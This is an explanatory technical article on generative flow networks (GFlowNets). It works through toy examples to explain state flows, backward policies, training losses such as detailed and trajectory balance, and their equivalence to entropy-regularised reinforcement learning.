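# GFlowNet flow functions as value functions: do they look ahead?

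## How a GFlowNet builds objects and what its flow measures

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is a neural network that builds an object one step at a time, with some randomness at each step, so that it produces each finished object with a probability proportional to a score called the object's reward. If one molecule has twice the reward of another, a well-trained GFlowNet produces it twice as often. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, so a perfect reward maximiser would build the best molecule every time.

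*Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (Bengio, Jain and colleagues, June 2021) introduced the GFlowNet with drug discovery in mind. Laboratories test candidate molecules in large batches, chosen using a computer score that only approximates the real assay, so filling a batch with near-copies of one high scorer is risky. The paper's molecule-building problem had up to 10^16 possible states, with between 100 and 2,000 possible actions at each. On a score that mostly ran from 0 to 10, the GFlowNet found more than 1,500 distinct molecular scaffolds above 8, while MARS, a sampler that works by repeated small edits, found fewer than 100.

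*GFlowNet Foundations* (Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues, November 2021) supplied the general theory and most of the definitions still in use. Its first author is Yoshua Bengio, not Emmanuel Bengio, who was first author of the June paper. Researchers have since applied GFlowNets to combinatorial optimisation, probabilistic inference, text and images (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*).

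A GFlowNet receives its reward only when an object is complete, but it must also take the early steps in the right proportions. It therefore needs an explicit or implicit estimate of the reward downstream of each partly built object. This estimate, called the flow, looks a lot like the forecasts of future reward that reinforcement learning systems use, which raises the question of whether a GFlowNet looks ahead.

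### Building one step at a time

A state is a partly or fully built object, such as a half-written sentence or a molecule with three fragments attached. Building steps link the states into a directed graph, which has no cycles because every step adds something. Construction starts from a single initial state s₀, such as an empty molecule or an empty set, and ends at a finished object x, which receives a reward R(x). The route from s₀ to x is called a trajectory.

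At each state, the GFlowNet samples its next step from its forward policy, P_F(t | s), which gives the probability of moving from state s to state t. (In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for picking actions.) These probabilities depend only on the current state, not on the route that led there. If they reflect anything about later steps, the network must therefore have computed it from the current state.

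A toy case small enough to solve by hand makes this concrete. The objects are pairs drawn from three items a, b and c, and the order of picking does not matter. The items carry factors of 4, 2 and 1, and a pair's reward is the product of its factors:

- R(ab) = 8
- R(ac) = 4
- R(bc) = 2

The rewards add up to 14, so a correct sampler returns ab with probability 8/14 (57%), ac with 4/14 (29%) and bc with 2/14 (14%). The second pick is easy enough, because each option completes a pair with a known reward. It is harder to decide how often to start with a, because a is not yet a finished pair.

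### Flow, and why adding up rewards is not enough

One natural way to choose the first item is in proportion to the total reward of all the objects still reachable from it. From a, the builder can reach ab and ac, whose rewards total 12. The total is 10 from b and 6 from c, so the builder would start with a, b or c with probabilities in the ratio 12:10:6.

This works whenever the graph is a tree, meaning that only one route leads to each state, as when a program writes text from left to right. On a tree, the flow of a state is the total reward of the finished objects below it (*One Proposal for Every Margin*, 2026). When several routes lead to the same object, the recipe generally fails. Bengio and colleagues proved in their June 2021 paper that it then produces each object with probability proportional to its reward multiplied by the number of routes to it.

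The error cancels in the toy case because every pair has exactly two routes. Suppose instead that c could never come first. Then ab has two routes while ac and bc have one each, and the recipe returns ab with probability 16/22, or 73%, when it should still be 57%. The number of routes to a molecule can grow exponentially with its size, so the recipe would sample large molecules far more often than their rewards justify.

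The remedy is to stop counting the same reward twice, and the picture behind it is plumbing. Imagine 14 litres of water entering at s₀, splitting at every junction, and draining away at the finished objects, with exactly R(x) litres leaving at x. The state flow F(s) is the amount of water that passes through state s. The edge flow F(s → t) is the amount that runs along one particular step. Nothing leaks, so at every state in between, the water flowing in equals the water flowing out. The total at the start, Z, equals the sum of all the rewards. The forward policy then follows by division:

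P_F(t | s) = F(s → t) / F(s)

Bengio and colleagues showed that any flow that obeys these rules gives a sampler that produces object x with probability R(x)/Z and passes through state s during construction with probability F(s)/Z.

The rules leave one thing open. Eight litres have to drain at ab, but how many of them arrive by way of a, and how many by way of b? The backward policy P_B settles this. It gives, for each state t, the probability P_B(s | t) that the state just before it was s. Walk backward from a finished object x, one step at a time, and there is some probability P_B(s | x) of passing through s on the way to the start. Pan, Malkin and colleagues (2023), in *Better Training of GFlowNets with Local Credit and Incomplete Trajectories*, write the state flow in terms of this probability, on their way to a "forward-looking" variant that factors out reward already earned:

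F(s) = Σₓ P_B(s | x) × R(x)

The flow through s is the sum, over all finished objects, of each object's reward multiplied by the share of its backward routes that run through s. Each object's reward is divided among its routes, so the sum counts no reward twice.

The simplest backward policy is uniform, which gives every possible predecessor an equal chance. In the toy case, half of each pair's reward then flows back to each of its two items. So F(a) = 4 + 2 = 6, F(b) = 4 + 1 = 5 and F(c) = 2 + 1 = 3, which add up to the total reward of 14.

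| State | Flow | Probabilities of the next step |
|---|---|---|
| start | 14 | a 6/14, b 5/14, c 3/14 |
| a | 6 | ab 4/6, ac 2/6 |
| b | 5 | ab 4/5, bc 1/5 |
| c | 3 | ac 2/3, bc 1/3 |

The pair ab can be built in two ways. Starting with a and then adding b has probability 6/14 × 4/6 = 4/14, and starting with b and then adding a has probability 5/14 × 4/5 = 4/14, for a correct total of 8/14. The same calculation gives 4/14 for ac and 2/14 for bc. It also corrects the version in which c can never come first. The flows there are F(a) = 8 and F(b) = 6, and the probability of ab returns to 8/14.

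The backward policy doesn't have to be uniform. *GFlowNet Foundations* explains why designers can choose it freely, and mentions giving all predecessors equal weight, preferring shorter routes, or learning a P_B that makes the rest of the training easier. *Evaluating GFlowNet from partial episodes for stable and flexible policy-based training* (Niu, Wu and Qian, 2026) likewise says that training aims to produce finished objects in proportion to reward, whatever the backward policy. The choice does change the intermediate flows, and each backward policy has exactly one corresponding flow.

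Changing the backward policy can change the flows a lot. If it sends three quarters of each pair's reward to whichever item comes later in the alphabet, F(a) drops from 6 to 3, F(b) rises to 6.5 and F(c) rises to 4.5. The builder now starts with a only 21% of the time, down from 43%, although a belongs to the two best pairs. It still produces ab 8 times in 14. F(a) therefore depends both on the rewards downstream of a and on how the designers, or the training, divide the credit among routes.

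### How training finds the flow

A person can work out the flow on paper for seven states but not for 10^16, so a network estimates the relevant quantities, and training makes these estimates more consistent with each other. The known training methods differ in which consistency condition they use, and so in what the network has to learn.

The June 2021 paper used flow matching. The network learns only the edge flows, and training penalises any difference between the total flow into a state and the total flow out. Computing this difference requires summing over every step into and out of the state, which is awkward when there are thousands.

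Detailed balance, from *GFlowNet Foundations*, avoids those sums by looking at one step at a time. For every step from s to t it requires

F(s) × P_F(t | s) = F(t) × P_B(s | t)

with F(x) = R(x) at finished objects. Here the network learns a flow for every state, a forward policy and, unless the designers fix it, a backward policy. For the step from a to ab, the left side is 6 × 4/6 = 4 and the right side is 8 × 1/2 = 4.

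Suppose that halfway through training the network's estimate of F(a) is 10. The left side becomes 6.67, and training penalises the squared logarithm of the ratio between the two sides, which is about 0.26. The next update lowers the estimate of F(a). The lower estimate affects how often the builder picks a first only later, when training checks the step from the start to a. Information about the reward moves backward through the graph step by step, much as in temporal-difference learning, the standard reinforcement learning technique of correcting the estimate for one state using the estimate for the next.

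On long constructions this is slow. Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, proposed checking a whole trajectory at once. For every route s₀ → s₁ → … → x, trajectory balance requires

Z × P_F(s₁ | s₀) × … × P_F(x | sₙ₋₁) = R(x) × P_B(sₙ₋₁ | x) × … × P_B(s₀ | s₁)

For the route through a to ab, the left side is 14 × 6/14 × 4/6 = 4. The right side is 8 × 1/2 × 1 = 4, where the last factor is 1 because a single item can only have come from the empty set. The network learns the forward policy, the backward policy (unless the designers fix it) and the single number Z, but not the flow through any intermediate state.

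That makes it hard to treat the flow as something the network looks up. Z and the forward policy still determine a flow, since the flow through a state s is Z times the probability that construction passes through s. For a, that gives 14 × 6/14 = 6, as before. But no part of the network outputs the 6, and recovering the flow of a state deep in a large graph would mean summing the probabilities of every route to it. So some GFlowNets output the flow explicitly, while in others it is only implied by Z and the policy.

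Madan, Rector-Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Learning GFlowNets from partial episodes for improved convergence and stability*, put the two approaches under one roof. Their subtrajectory balance applies to any stretch of a route, from a state sₘ to a later state sₙ:

F(sₘ) × (forward probabilities along the stretch) = F(sₙ) × (backward probabilities along the stretch)

For a stretch of one step, the condition reduces to detailed balance, and for a stretch from start to finish, it becomes trajectory balance. A route of n steps contains n(n+1)/2 stretches, which is three in the toy case, and a parameter λ sets the weight of long stretches relative to short ones. The network learns the same quantities as under detailed balance.

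The compromise uses the flow to make training less noisy. Under trajectory balance, the training signal for an early step is noisy because it depends on the random steps that follow. A learned F(s) can stand in for those steps, which makes the signal steadier but adds some bias while the estimate is still wrong. Madan and colleagues compare F(s) to the critic in actor-critic methods, a second network that estimates future reward to steady the training of the policy. In their experiments, the compromise converged in fewer training steps and could train samplers on longer constructions with sparser rewards than earlier methods could.

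| Condition | What training checks | What the network learns |
|---|---|---|
| Flow matching | each state | edge flows |
| Detailed balance | each step | state flows, P_F, P_B |
| Trajectory balance | each complete route | Z, P_F, P_B |
| Subtrajectory balance | stretches of any length | state flows, P_F, P_B |

Flow matching, detailed balance and trajectory balance each guarantee correct sampling if they hold exactly everywhere, and so does subtrajectory balance if it holds on stretches of every length. Real training doesn't satisfy these conditions exactly, but Hu and colleagues proved that a small average error still keeps the sampler close to its target if the training examples cover the parts of the graph where the two sides of the condition differ. A low loss is therefore much weaker evidence of accurate sampling if training rarely visited the places where the flow is wrong.

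### Three questions inside "does it look ahead?"

In reinforcement learning, a value function gives the total reward to expect from each state onward under a given policy. For example, a tic-tac-toe program might keep a table of its estimated chance of winning from every board and move to whichever reachable board has the highest estimate. It can set a trap that closes two moves later without working through any of its opponent's replies, because thousands of earlier games have already shaped the estimates. A different program might keep no table and instead simulate each move and the replies that follow to the end of the game before choosing.

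Both programs have lookahead in the broad sense, because what they do now depends on what later steps can lead to, however that dependence arose. Only the program with the imaginary board searches, meaning that it generates possible continuations and evaluates them when it chooses. People who ask whether a GFlowNet looks ahead may mean either of these, or something stronger than both, and the answer can depend on which they mean.

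One can test whether a GFlowNet's choices depend on future rewards by changing a reward and recomputing the correct flow. In the toy case with the uniform backward policy, raising R(ab) from 8 to 20 lowers the chance of starting with c from 3/14 (21%) to 3/26 (12%). The first step shifts toward ab even though nothing about c itself has changed. By this test, a GFlowNet with the correct flow has lookahead.

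Changing the reward after training tests whether a system computes the future at the moment of choice. A program that searches and can call the new reward function will respond on its next move. A network that only uses values it learned earlier will keep starting with c 21% of the time until someone retrains it.

**Does the system compare outcomes in order to bring one about?** This is planning toward outcomes, the hardest of the three to pin down. A full planner would compare ab, ac and bc, choose ab because it is best, and pick a or b first in order to build it. Even when it works perfectly, the toy sampler builds bc, the worst pair, one time in seven, so it hardly seems to be pursuing the best outcome. But the probability of its first step comes from a sum in which the rewards of different outcomes are weighed against each other, and someone could fairly call that a comparison.

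Answering yes to one question does not mean the answer to the others is yes. The tic-tac-toe table depends on the future and involves no search, yet its owner would readily describe it as trying to win.

Whether GFlowNet flows look ahead depends largely on what one takes the flow to be, and the two founding papers contain the beginnings of three views. In a footnote, Bengio and colleagues called the flow close to the value functions of reinforcement learning. Later work, recounted in *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling* (2026), made this exact for a fixed backward policy. GFlowNet training is then a form of reinforcement learning that also rewards randomness, and the logarithm of the flow is a "soft" value function. In *GFlowNet Foundations*, Bengio and colleagues described flows as unnormalised probabilities, which suggests that F(s) measures how much probability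 mass passes through a state and does not rank states. In a third view, suggested by the abstract of the June 2021 paper, training "amortizes the cost of search", so the flow is lookahead carried out during training and stored in the network's weights.

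## The view that flow is a value function

*Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues, 2023) proves the theorem behind the claim that the logarithm of the flow is a soft value. Anyone who accepts that claim, and who agrees that the tic-tac-toe program with the table of values looks ahead, will have trouble denying that a GFlowNet does too.

### Paying for randomness

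Ordinary reinforcement learning can't produce a GFlowNet, because maximising reward alone leads to a deterministic or nearly deterministic policy. Soft reinforcement learning, or maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, adds the policy's entropy to the reward at every state. Entropy measures how unpredictable the next step is. It is 0 for a certain choice, log 2 (about 0.69) for a fair coin flip and log n for an even choice among n options. The soft value of a state is the expected total of reward and entropy from there onward.

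Two equations determine the best achievable soft values. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) gives them for problems like building a molecule, where each action has a certain result and later rewards count as much as early ones. With entropy and reward weighted equally, they are:

Q(s, t) = r(s, t) + V(t)

V(s) = log Σₜ exp Q(s, t)

r(s, t) is the reward for the step from s to t, and Q(s, t) is the value of taking that step and acting optimally afterwards. Ordinary reinforcement learning sets V(s) to the largest Q. The log-sum-exp in the second equation is a softened maximum, which is a little above the largest Q when there are other good options. The best policy takes each step with probability exp(Q(s, t) − V(s)).

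### Why a reward at the end is not enough

The obvious way to set this up is to give a reward of log R(x) for finishing object x and no reward before that. Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues proved in the June 2021 paper that this works on a tree. On other graphs, it brings back the route-counting error, because soft reinforcement learning gives every *route* to x a probability proportional to R(x).

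Suppose two objects, x and y, each have a reward of 1. The builder starts with either p or q. It can reach only x from p, but either x or y from q, so x has two routes and y has one. Working backward, V(p) = log 1 = 0, V(q) = log(1 + 1) = log 2 and V(start) = log 3. The best policy therefore starts with p a third of the time and with q two thirds of the time, and it produces x in 2/3 of cases, whereas a correct sampler would produce x in half.

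For about two years, this seemed to settle the question. *GFlowNet Foundations* concluded that soft reinforcement learning and GFlowNets coincide only on trees, and *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (Deleu, Nouri et al., 2024) reports that researchers long thought the connection was superficial in all other cases.

### The theorem and its proof

Tiapkin and colleagues removed the bias by charging a toll on every step. Their reward scheme has two parts:

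- a building step from s to t earns log P_B(s | t), which is zero or negative
- finishing object x earns log R(x)

The entropy weight must be exactly 1, there is no discounting, and the backward policy stays fixed. Their Theorem 1 states that the optimal policy is then P_F, that V(s) = log F(s), and that Q(s, t) = log F(s → t). (Ordinary action values, which leave out the entropy, generally differ from flow.)

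With a uniform backward policy, both steps into x now carry a penalty of log 2, and the step into y carries none. The values become V(p) = log ½, V(q) = log(½ + 1) = log 1.5 and V(start) = log 2. The builder starts with p a quarter of the time, and it produces x with probability ¼ + ¾ × ⅓ = ½, as it should. The penalties work because they make the probability of each route to x proportional to R(x) times the route's backward probability. These backward probabilities add up to 1, so the routes together count x's reward once, however many there are.

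The proof starts at the finished objects and moves backward. A finished object has V(x) = log R(x), which equals log F(x) by definition. Now take a state s and suppose the claim already holds for every state t that one step can reach. Then

Q(s, t) = log P_B(s | t) + log F(t) = log F(s → t)

because P_B(s | t) is the fraction of t's flow that arrives from s. Putting this into the second equation gives

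V(s) = log Σₜ F(s → t) = log F(s)

because the flow out of s adds up to F(s). The policy exp(Q − V) is F(s → t)/F(s), which is the forward policy. The graph has no cycles, so the argument eventually reaches every state.

In the three-item toy case, adding b to a gives a reward of −log 2 and then log 8, for a total of log 4. Adding c gives −log 2 and then log 4, for a total of log 2. So V(a) = log(4 + 2) = log 6, or 1.79, which matches a's flow of 6. The definition of soft value gives the same number. The policy at a picks b two thirds of the time, so the expected total reward is ⅔ × 1.39 + ⅓ × 0.69 = 1.16. Adding the entropy of that choice, 0.64, gives 1.79.

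Deleu and colleagues showed that the correction to the reward doesn't have to be spread over every step, as long as it adds up to the right total along every route. Mohammadpour, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum entropy GFlowNets with soft Q-learning*, in effect put the whole correction at the end. The reward for finishing x becomes log R(x) − log n(x), where n(x) is the number of routes to x. This corresponds to the backward policy that makes construction as random as correct sampling allows. Counting routes is infeasible in a large graph, but they proved that log n is a soft value for the reversed problem of taking objects apart with no rewards, so a network can learn it by the same methods.

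Moving the correction doesn't change the optimal policy, but it does change the values of states. In the toy case, the finished pair ab has a value of log 8 − log 2 = log 4 under the scheme of Mohammadpour and colleagues, although its log flow is log 8. In general, a state's value under their scheme is its log flow minus log n(s). So V = log F holds exactly when rewards are placed as Tiapkin and colleagues placed them, but not for every reward scheme that produces the same sampler.

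Flow can also be connected to a value function without using entropy. *Random Policy Evaluation Uncovers Policies of Generative Flow Networks* (2024) links GFlowNets to standard reinforcement learning by evaluating a random policy.

### What the optimal policy maximises

A reinforcement learner maximises something, and Tiapkin and colleagues worked out what it is here. Their Proposition 1 covers every policy π, good or bad:

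V^π(start) = log Z − KL(routes under π ‖ target routes)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when they match. To draw a target route, one picks an object x with probability R(x)/Z and walks backward from it using P_B. The formula follows from writing the value as the average over routes of log R(x) plus the sum of log P_B minus the sum of log π. This equals log Z plus the average logarithm of the ratio of target to actual route probability.

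Since log Z is constant, a policy can raise its value only by bringing its routes closer to the target. Three policies for the toy case show how much this differs from ordinary reward maximisation.

| Policy | Expected log reward | Tolls | Entropy | Value at start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always build ab, in random order | 2.08 | −0.69 | 0.69 | 2.08 = log 8 |
| Make every choice at random | 1.39 | −0.69 | 1.79 | 2.48 = log 12 |
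| Correct GFlowNet | 1.68 | −0.69 | 1.65 | 2.64 = log 14 |

The policy that always builds the best pair scores worst of the three, below a policy that ignores the rewards. A GFlowNet is mathematically a reinforcement learner, but it learns to maximise agreement with a distribution.

The proposition can also be used to bound a policy's sampling error. The gap between the policy's value and log Z is at least as large as the KL divergence between the distribution of objects it produces and the correct distribution. A policy whose value is nearly optimal therefore samples objects in nearly the correct proportions.

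### Old algorithms under new names

The correspondence extends to the training methods. A Q-network is a neural network that estimates Q for each available step. Training pushes each estimate toward r(s, t) + V(t), where V(t) comes from a lagging copy of the network. In the "duelling" design, one part of the network estimates the value of the state and another estimates how each step compares with that value. In the soft version, Q(s, t) = V(s) + log π(t | s).

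Tiapkin and colleagues replaced V with log F, π with P_F and the reward with log P_B. The squared error of the Q-network then becomes

[log F(s) + log P_F(t | s) − log P_B(s | t) − log F(t)]²

which is the detailed balance loss. When a half-trained network puts the flow of a at 10 instead of 6, the resulting penalty of 0.26 is the squared error of a Q-network that overrates the step from a to ab by 0.51. The derivation also explains the logarithms in GFlowNet losses, which earlier papers had justified only as a way to avoid numerical trouble. The remaining differences are technical: the Q-network method keeps a lagging copy and a store of past steps, and it doesn't learn a backward policy.

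Path consistency learning, published in 2017, trains a policy and a soft value function to agree along parts of a route. Deleu and colleagues also found that, with the corrected rewards, its loss equals that of subtrajectory balance up to a constant factor, and over complete routes it becomes trajectory balance. In these cases, GFlowNet researchers had reinvented methods from soft reinforcement learning.

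If the methods are equivalent, they should perform alike, and Deleu and colleagues tested this on three kinds of problem. The largest was building evolutionary trees for sets of species, with six datasets. They measured the correlation between each sampler's log probabilities and the log rewards, where 1 is perfect. On the third dataset, detailed balance scored 0.86 and its counterpart, soft Q-learning, scored 0.85. Trajectory balance scored 0.58 and its counterpart, path consistency learning, scored 0.61. Across all six datasets, each method scored within 0.05 of its counterpart.

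### Finding the value function inside a policy

Trajectory balance trains no state flows, which looks like a problem for the value-function view. But the flows it leaves implicit are easier to recover than by adding up the probabilities of every route. Detailed balance gives F(t) = F(s) × P_F(t | s)/P_B(s | t) for a single step. Chaining the steps from the start to any state s gives

F(s) = Z × (product of P_F along the path) / (product of P_B along the path)

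The formula gives the same value for a state along any path to it. For ab by way of a, the product is 14 × 6/14 × 4/6 = 4, and dividing by 1 × ½ gives 8. By way of b, the product is 14 × 5/14 × 4/5 = 4, and dividing by ½ again gives 8. So one can recover the value of a state twenty steps deep by evaluating the policy and the backward policy along any twenty-step path to it.

The paths to a state give exactly the same flow only if training has succeeded. Suppose the network starts with a in 50% of samples instead of 43%, and with b in 30% instead of 36%, but gets everything else right. The flow of ab is then 9.3 when calculated through a and 6.7 through b. The value function implied by a real network's policy is therefore imprecise, and the disagreement between paths shows how imprecise it is.

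The policy gives relative values even without Z or P_B. At state a, it picks b twice as often as c, so exp(Q) is twice as large for the step to b as for the step to c.

Trajectory balance is also directly linked to reinforcement learning. Tiapkin and colleagues showed that when training uses routes sampled from the current policy, the average trajectory balance update to the policy points in the direction that raises V^π(start) fastest. Trajectory balance is then a policy gradient method, meaning that it improves the policy directly, and log Z is the baseline against which each route is scored.

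### Training samplers with standard reinforcement learning

In June 2021, Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues tried standard reinforcement learning algorithms and got poor samplers. Tiapkin and colleagues argue that those algorithms were solving a different problem, because the runs had no per-step penalties and did not hold the entropy weight at 1.

Tiapkin and colleagues tested Munchausen DQN, a Q-network method that adds a fraction of the current policy's log probability to each training target. They compared it with trajectory balance, detailed balance and subtrajectory balance on three tasks.

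The first task used two- and four-dimensional grids with high rewards near the corners and wide areas of very low reward between them. With a uniform backward policy, Munchausen DQN approached the correct distribution faster than all three GFlowNet methods. When the GFlowNet methods learned their backward policies, subtrajectory balance sometimes did better than Munchausen DQN, but the other two still did worse.

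On the molecule problem from the June 2021 paper, Munchausen DQN matched the rewards more closely than trajectory balance and detailed balance did, and about as closely as subtrajectory balance. It found more distinct high-scoring molecules than any of the three. The third task was to fill in strings of 120 bits in any order, with rewards that rose as a string got closer to one of 60 hidden targets. Munchausen DQN matched these rewards at least as well as the other methods in four of five settings, and less well than subtrajectory balance in the fifth. It found more of the targets than detailed balance did, and about as many as the other two methods.

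These results are good for an off-the-shelf algorithm, though not overwhelming. They show that soft reinforcement learning can sample in proportion to reward on graphs with many routes. *Improving GFlowNets with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2024) took a natural next step by using tree search with soft values.

More recent work has moved from Q-networks to policy gradients. In *GFlowNet Training by Policy Gradients*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) classed existing GFlowNet objectives as value-based and trained the policy directly instead. Their reward for each step is log(P_F/P_B), which changes as the policy changes. Niu and colleagues (2026) trained the critic for such methods with a condition modelled on subtrajectory balance.

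*Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling* adapts proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for training language models after pretraining. PPO reuses each batch of samples for several updates and caps how much each update gains from changing the policy. The paper's version, Ent-PPO, adds the tolls and the full entropy term. Adding a learned critic to a plain policy gradient greatly improved performance on grids, short DNA sequences and small molecules. Even with a single pass over each batch, Ent-PPO matched or beat the established GFlowNet methods on those problems. Its lead was widest on the largest problem, building molecular graphs. The entropy correction mattered more as the number of passes over each batch increased, and without it performance stalled at 16 or 32 passes.

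The critic in Ent-PPO is a value function in the ordinary sense, but it estimates the value of the *current* policy, whereas log F is the value of the best one. If the toy builder chose evenly between b and c at state a, the value of a would be 1.73, or log 5.7, and it would reach log 6 only when the policy was the best one. The critic serves only as a baseline, so its errors make training noisier or slightly biased but don't change which policy is best. The sampler can run without the critic after training.

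*FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trained language models of 7 and 32 billion parameters to produce mathematical reasoning in proportion to reward, using a version of trajectory balance. The method learns only the total flow for each prompt, which a small three-layer network computes from the model's representation of the prompt. Nothing estimates the flow of a half-written answer. On six mathematics benchmarks, it beat PPO by an average of 5.1% and GRPO, which drops the critic and scores each answer against others to the same prompt, by 10.0%.

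Text written from left to right forms a tree, so P_B is always 1 and the log P_B terms are zero. In plain trajectory balance, the flow of a half-written answer would be Z times the probability of having written it. This relation no longer holds exactly in FlowRL, which divides log probabilities by the length of the answer to keep training stable on reasoning up to about 8,000 tokens, so its learned Z is not exactly the total reward. A policy can evidently learn to sample diverse, good answers with hardly any explicit value function. This makes the value-function view more convincing as an account of what the policy implies than of what the network computes.

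### Where the equivalence stops

The entropy weight has to be 1 if the tolls are unchanged. A weight of ½ has the same effect as squaring both the rewards and the backward probabilities. In the example with x and y, each of the two routes to x then counts for (½)² = ¼, so x gets ½ against 1 for y. The sampler returns x a third of the time, so the bias now favours the object with fewer routes. A designer who wants a sharper or flatter distribution can scale the tolls along with the entropy weight, which gives a correct sampler for R raised to a power.

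The proof also assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. Deleu and colleagues point out that researchers have not agreed on how to guarantee a correct sampler when results are random and an object can be built by several routes. This matters little for molecules, where choosing a fragment always adds that fragment. Cycles are less of an obstacle, because Morozov, Maksimov and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Non-Acyclic GFlowNets in Discrete Environments*, extended the theorem to graphs in which the builder can return to an earlier state, as when turning the faces of a Rubik's cube. In these graphs, the log flow is still the soft value, but the flow itself counts expected visits to a state, because a single route may pass through it several times.

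The most serious restriction is that the backward policy, P_B, must be fixed. According to *Optimizing Backward Policies in GFlowNets via Trajectory Likelihood Maximization* (2024), any reinforcement learning algorithm with entropy regularisation can train a GFlowNet when P_B is fixed. But many GFlowNets learn P_B alongside P_F, and because the rewards depend on P_B, they change while the policy is still learning. Tiapkin and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their theory and suggest treating the problem as a game in which one player sets the rewards and the other looks for a good policy. Niu, Wu and colleagues partly did this by treating the choice of backward policy as a second reinforcement learning problem and solving the two together.

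The gap concerns training more than the finished sampler. If a GFlowNet with a learned P_B satisfies detailed balance everywhere after training, the theorem applies with that P_B, and the log flows are optimal soft values for the corresponding tolls.

But the values include those penalties. In the toy case, the backward policy that favours the later letter raises the penalty for adding b or c to a from log 2 to log 4. This lowers the value of a from log 6 to log 3, which matches the halving of its flow.

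## The view that flow measures probability mass and does not rank outcomes

The definition of a flow does not use the idea of value. In *GFlowNet Foundations*, Bengio and colleagues start by assigning a non-negative amount of flow to each complete route through the graph. The flow of any set of routes is the sum over its members, and dividing by the total flow Z turns that sum into a probability. A state's flow is the sum over every route through that state, so F(s)/Z is the probability that construction passes through s. On this reading, a state with high flow is more likely to be visited than one with low flow, but it isn't necessarily better.

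In the toy case, the visit probabilities of all seven states add up to 3 rather than 1, because every construction visits the start, a single item and a pair.

Unlike an ordinary value, a state's flow depends on how likely construction is to reach that state. A winning chess position is worth just as much if players rarely reach it, because its value depends on how the game can go from there. A state that construction never reaches has zero flow, however good the objects beyond it. Z and the forward policy determine the flow, so one can calculate it for a state without examining anything beyond that state.

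### Training as inference

Statisticians often need samples from a distribution that they can write down only up to an unknown constant. Variational inference approximates this target with a distribution from a family that is easy to sample from, adjusting the parameters until the two are close. The target is usually a Bayesian posterior, where a hypothesis's probability is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the data under that hypothesis.

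A GFlowNet can do this if its reward is that product, and Z is then the overall probability of the data. Bengio and colleagues describe using a GFlowNet to sample causal graphs that could explain a dataset. The word "reward" is misleading here because a high reward means that a graph is a plausible explanation, whether or not anyone wants it to be true.

Whitammer, Lahlou and colleagues (2022), in *GFlowNets and Variational Inference*, showed that the resemblance extends to the training updates. Suppose training uses routes sampled from the current forward policy. The average gradient of the trajectory balance loss with respect to that policy is then exactly twice the gradient of

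KL(routes under P_F ‖ target routes)

which is a standard objective in variational inference. Whitammer and colleagues proved a similar match for subtrajectory balance, and according to Bengio and colleagues, Zimmermann and colleagues (2022) also proved partial equivalences between the two families.

When the routes come from a policy other than the current one, such as one that explores more, variational methods generally have to reweight each route, which can make the updates very noisy. Trajectory balance needs no reweighting, and Whitammer and colleagues argue that this helps a sampler cover targets with many separate peaks.

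Tiapkin and colleagues subtracted this same KL divergence from log Z to get a policy's soft value. An update that reduces the divergence therefore both raises the soft value and improves the approximate distribution, so the equivalence proofs don't show which description is better, and defenders of the probability view need other arguments.

Bengio and colleagues distinguish GFlowNets from reinforcement learning by their purpose. Reinforcement learning was developed for agents that act in an external world and have to discover how it responds. A GFlowNet's steps are more like those of a calculation, because the effect of each one is known in advance. A GFlowNet also has to sample each object with probability proportional to its reward, rather than find the best one.

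### The same future with different flows

A stronger argument is that flow depends on more than the future. Suppose the backward policy in the toy case routes every pair through its alphabetically first item. Both ab and ac then come from a, and bc comes from b. F(a) rises from 6 to 12 and F(c) falls from 3 to 0. The builder now picks a first 86% of the time and never picks c first, but it still produces ab with probability 12/14 × 8/12 = 8/14. The rewards haven't changed, and the best pair reachable from a still has reward 8.

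Routing every pair through its alphabetically *last* item is just as legitimate.

| First item | Best reachable reward | Total reachable reward | Flow, uniform | Flow, first item | Flow, last item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 8 | 12 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| b | 8 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| c | 4 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 6 |

With the flows in the last column, the builder starts with c 43% of the time and never with a, although the best pair from c is worth only half as much as the best pair from a. Ranking first moves by these flows would get the order backward. Shares of exactly zero are an extreme case, but shares near zero give similar flows. If the first item gets 99% of each pair's reward, F(a) is 11.88 and F(c) is 0.06.

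The finished pair contains a with probability 12/14 (86%) under all three backward policies. The probability of passing through the state a, where a is the only item so far, is 43%, 86% or 0%, depending on the backward policy.

Bengio and colleagues recover the total reachable reward with a "state-conditional" flow, which treats a state s as a new starting point and sends all the reward reachable from s through it. For state a in the toy case, this flow is 12 under any backward policy. However, the network has to learn a separate flow for each starting state. The 12 is also still a total, so you can't tell from it that the best pair is worth 8.

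Someone who regards flow as a soft value can correctly reply that changing the backward policy changes the per-step rewards, and that values should change when rewards do. But these rewards don't express preferences among outcomes, since a chemist can switch backward policies without changing how much she values any molecule.

Designers mostly choose backward policies to make training work better, which makes the flows even less like a ranking. *Optimizing Backward Policies in GFlowNets via Trajectory Likelihood Maximization* describes a method that alternates between two updates. The first makes the backward policy more likely to retrace the routes the forward policy has just taken, and the second trains the forward policy against the new backward policy. If the builder reaches ab mostly through a early in training, the first update assigns more of ab's reward to a, which raises F(a). The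 final flow of a state may therefore partly reflect which routes the builder took during training.

### Two doors

On a tree, each state has only one parent, so the backward policy is fixed and a state's flow depends only on the rewards reachable from it. *QGFN* (Lau, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which such a flow still fails to rank the options. An agent chooses between a left door, which leads to 100 more doors that each hide a reward of 1, and a right door, which leads to a single door that hides a reward of 100. Both options have a flow of 100.

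Both flows are 100, so a correct GFlowNet picks each door half the time. The ordinary action value, which is the expected reward after taking a step, is 1 for the left door and 100 for the right, so a builder that always chooses the higher action value always takes the right door.

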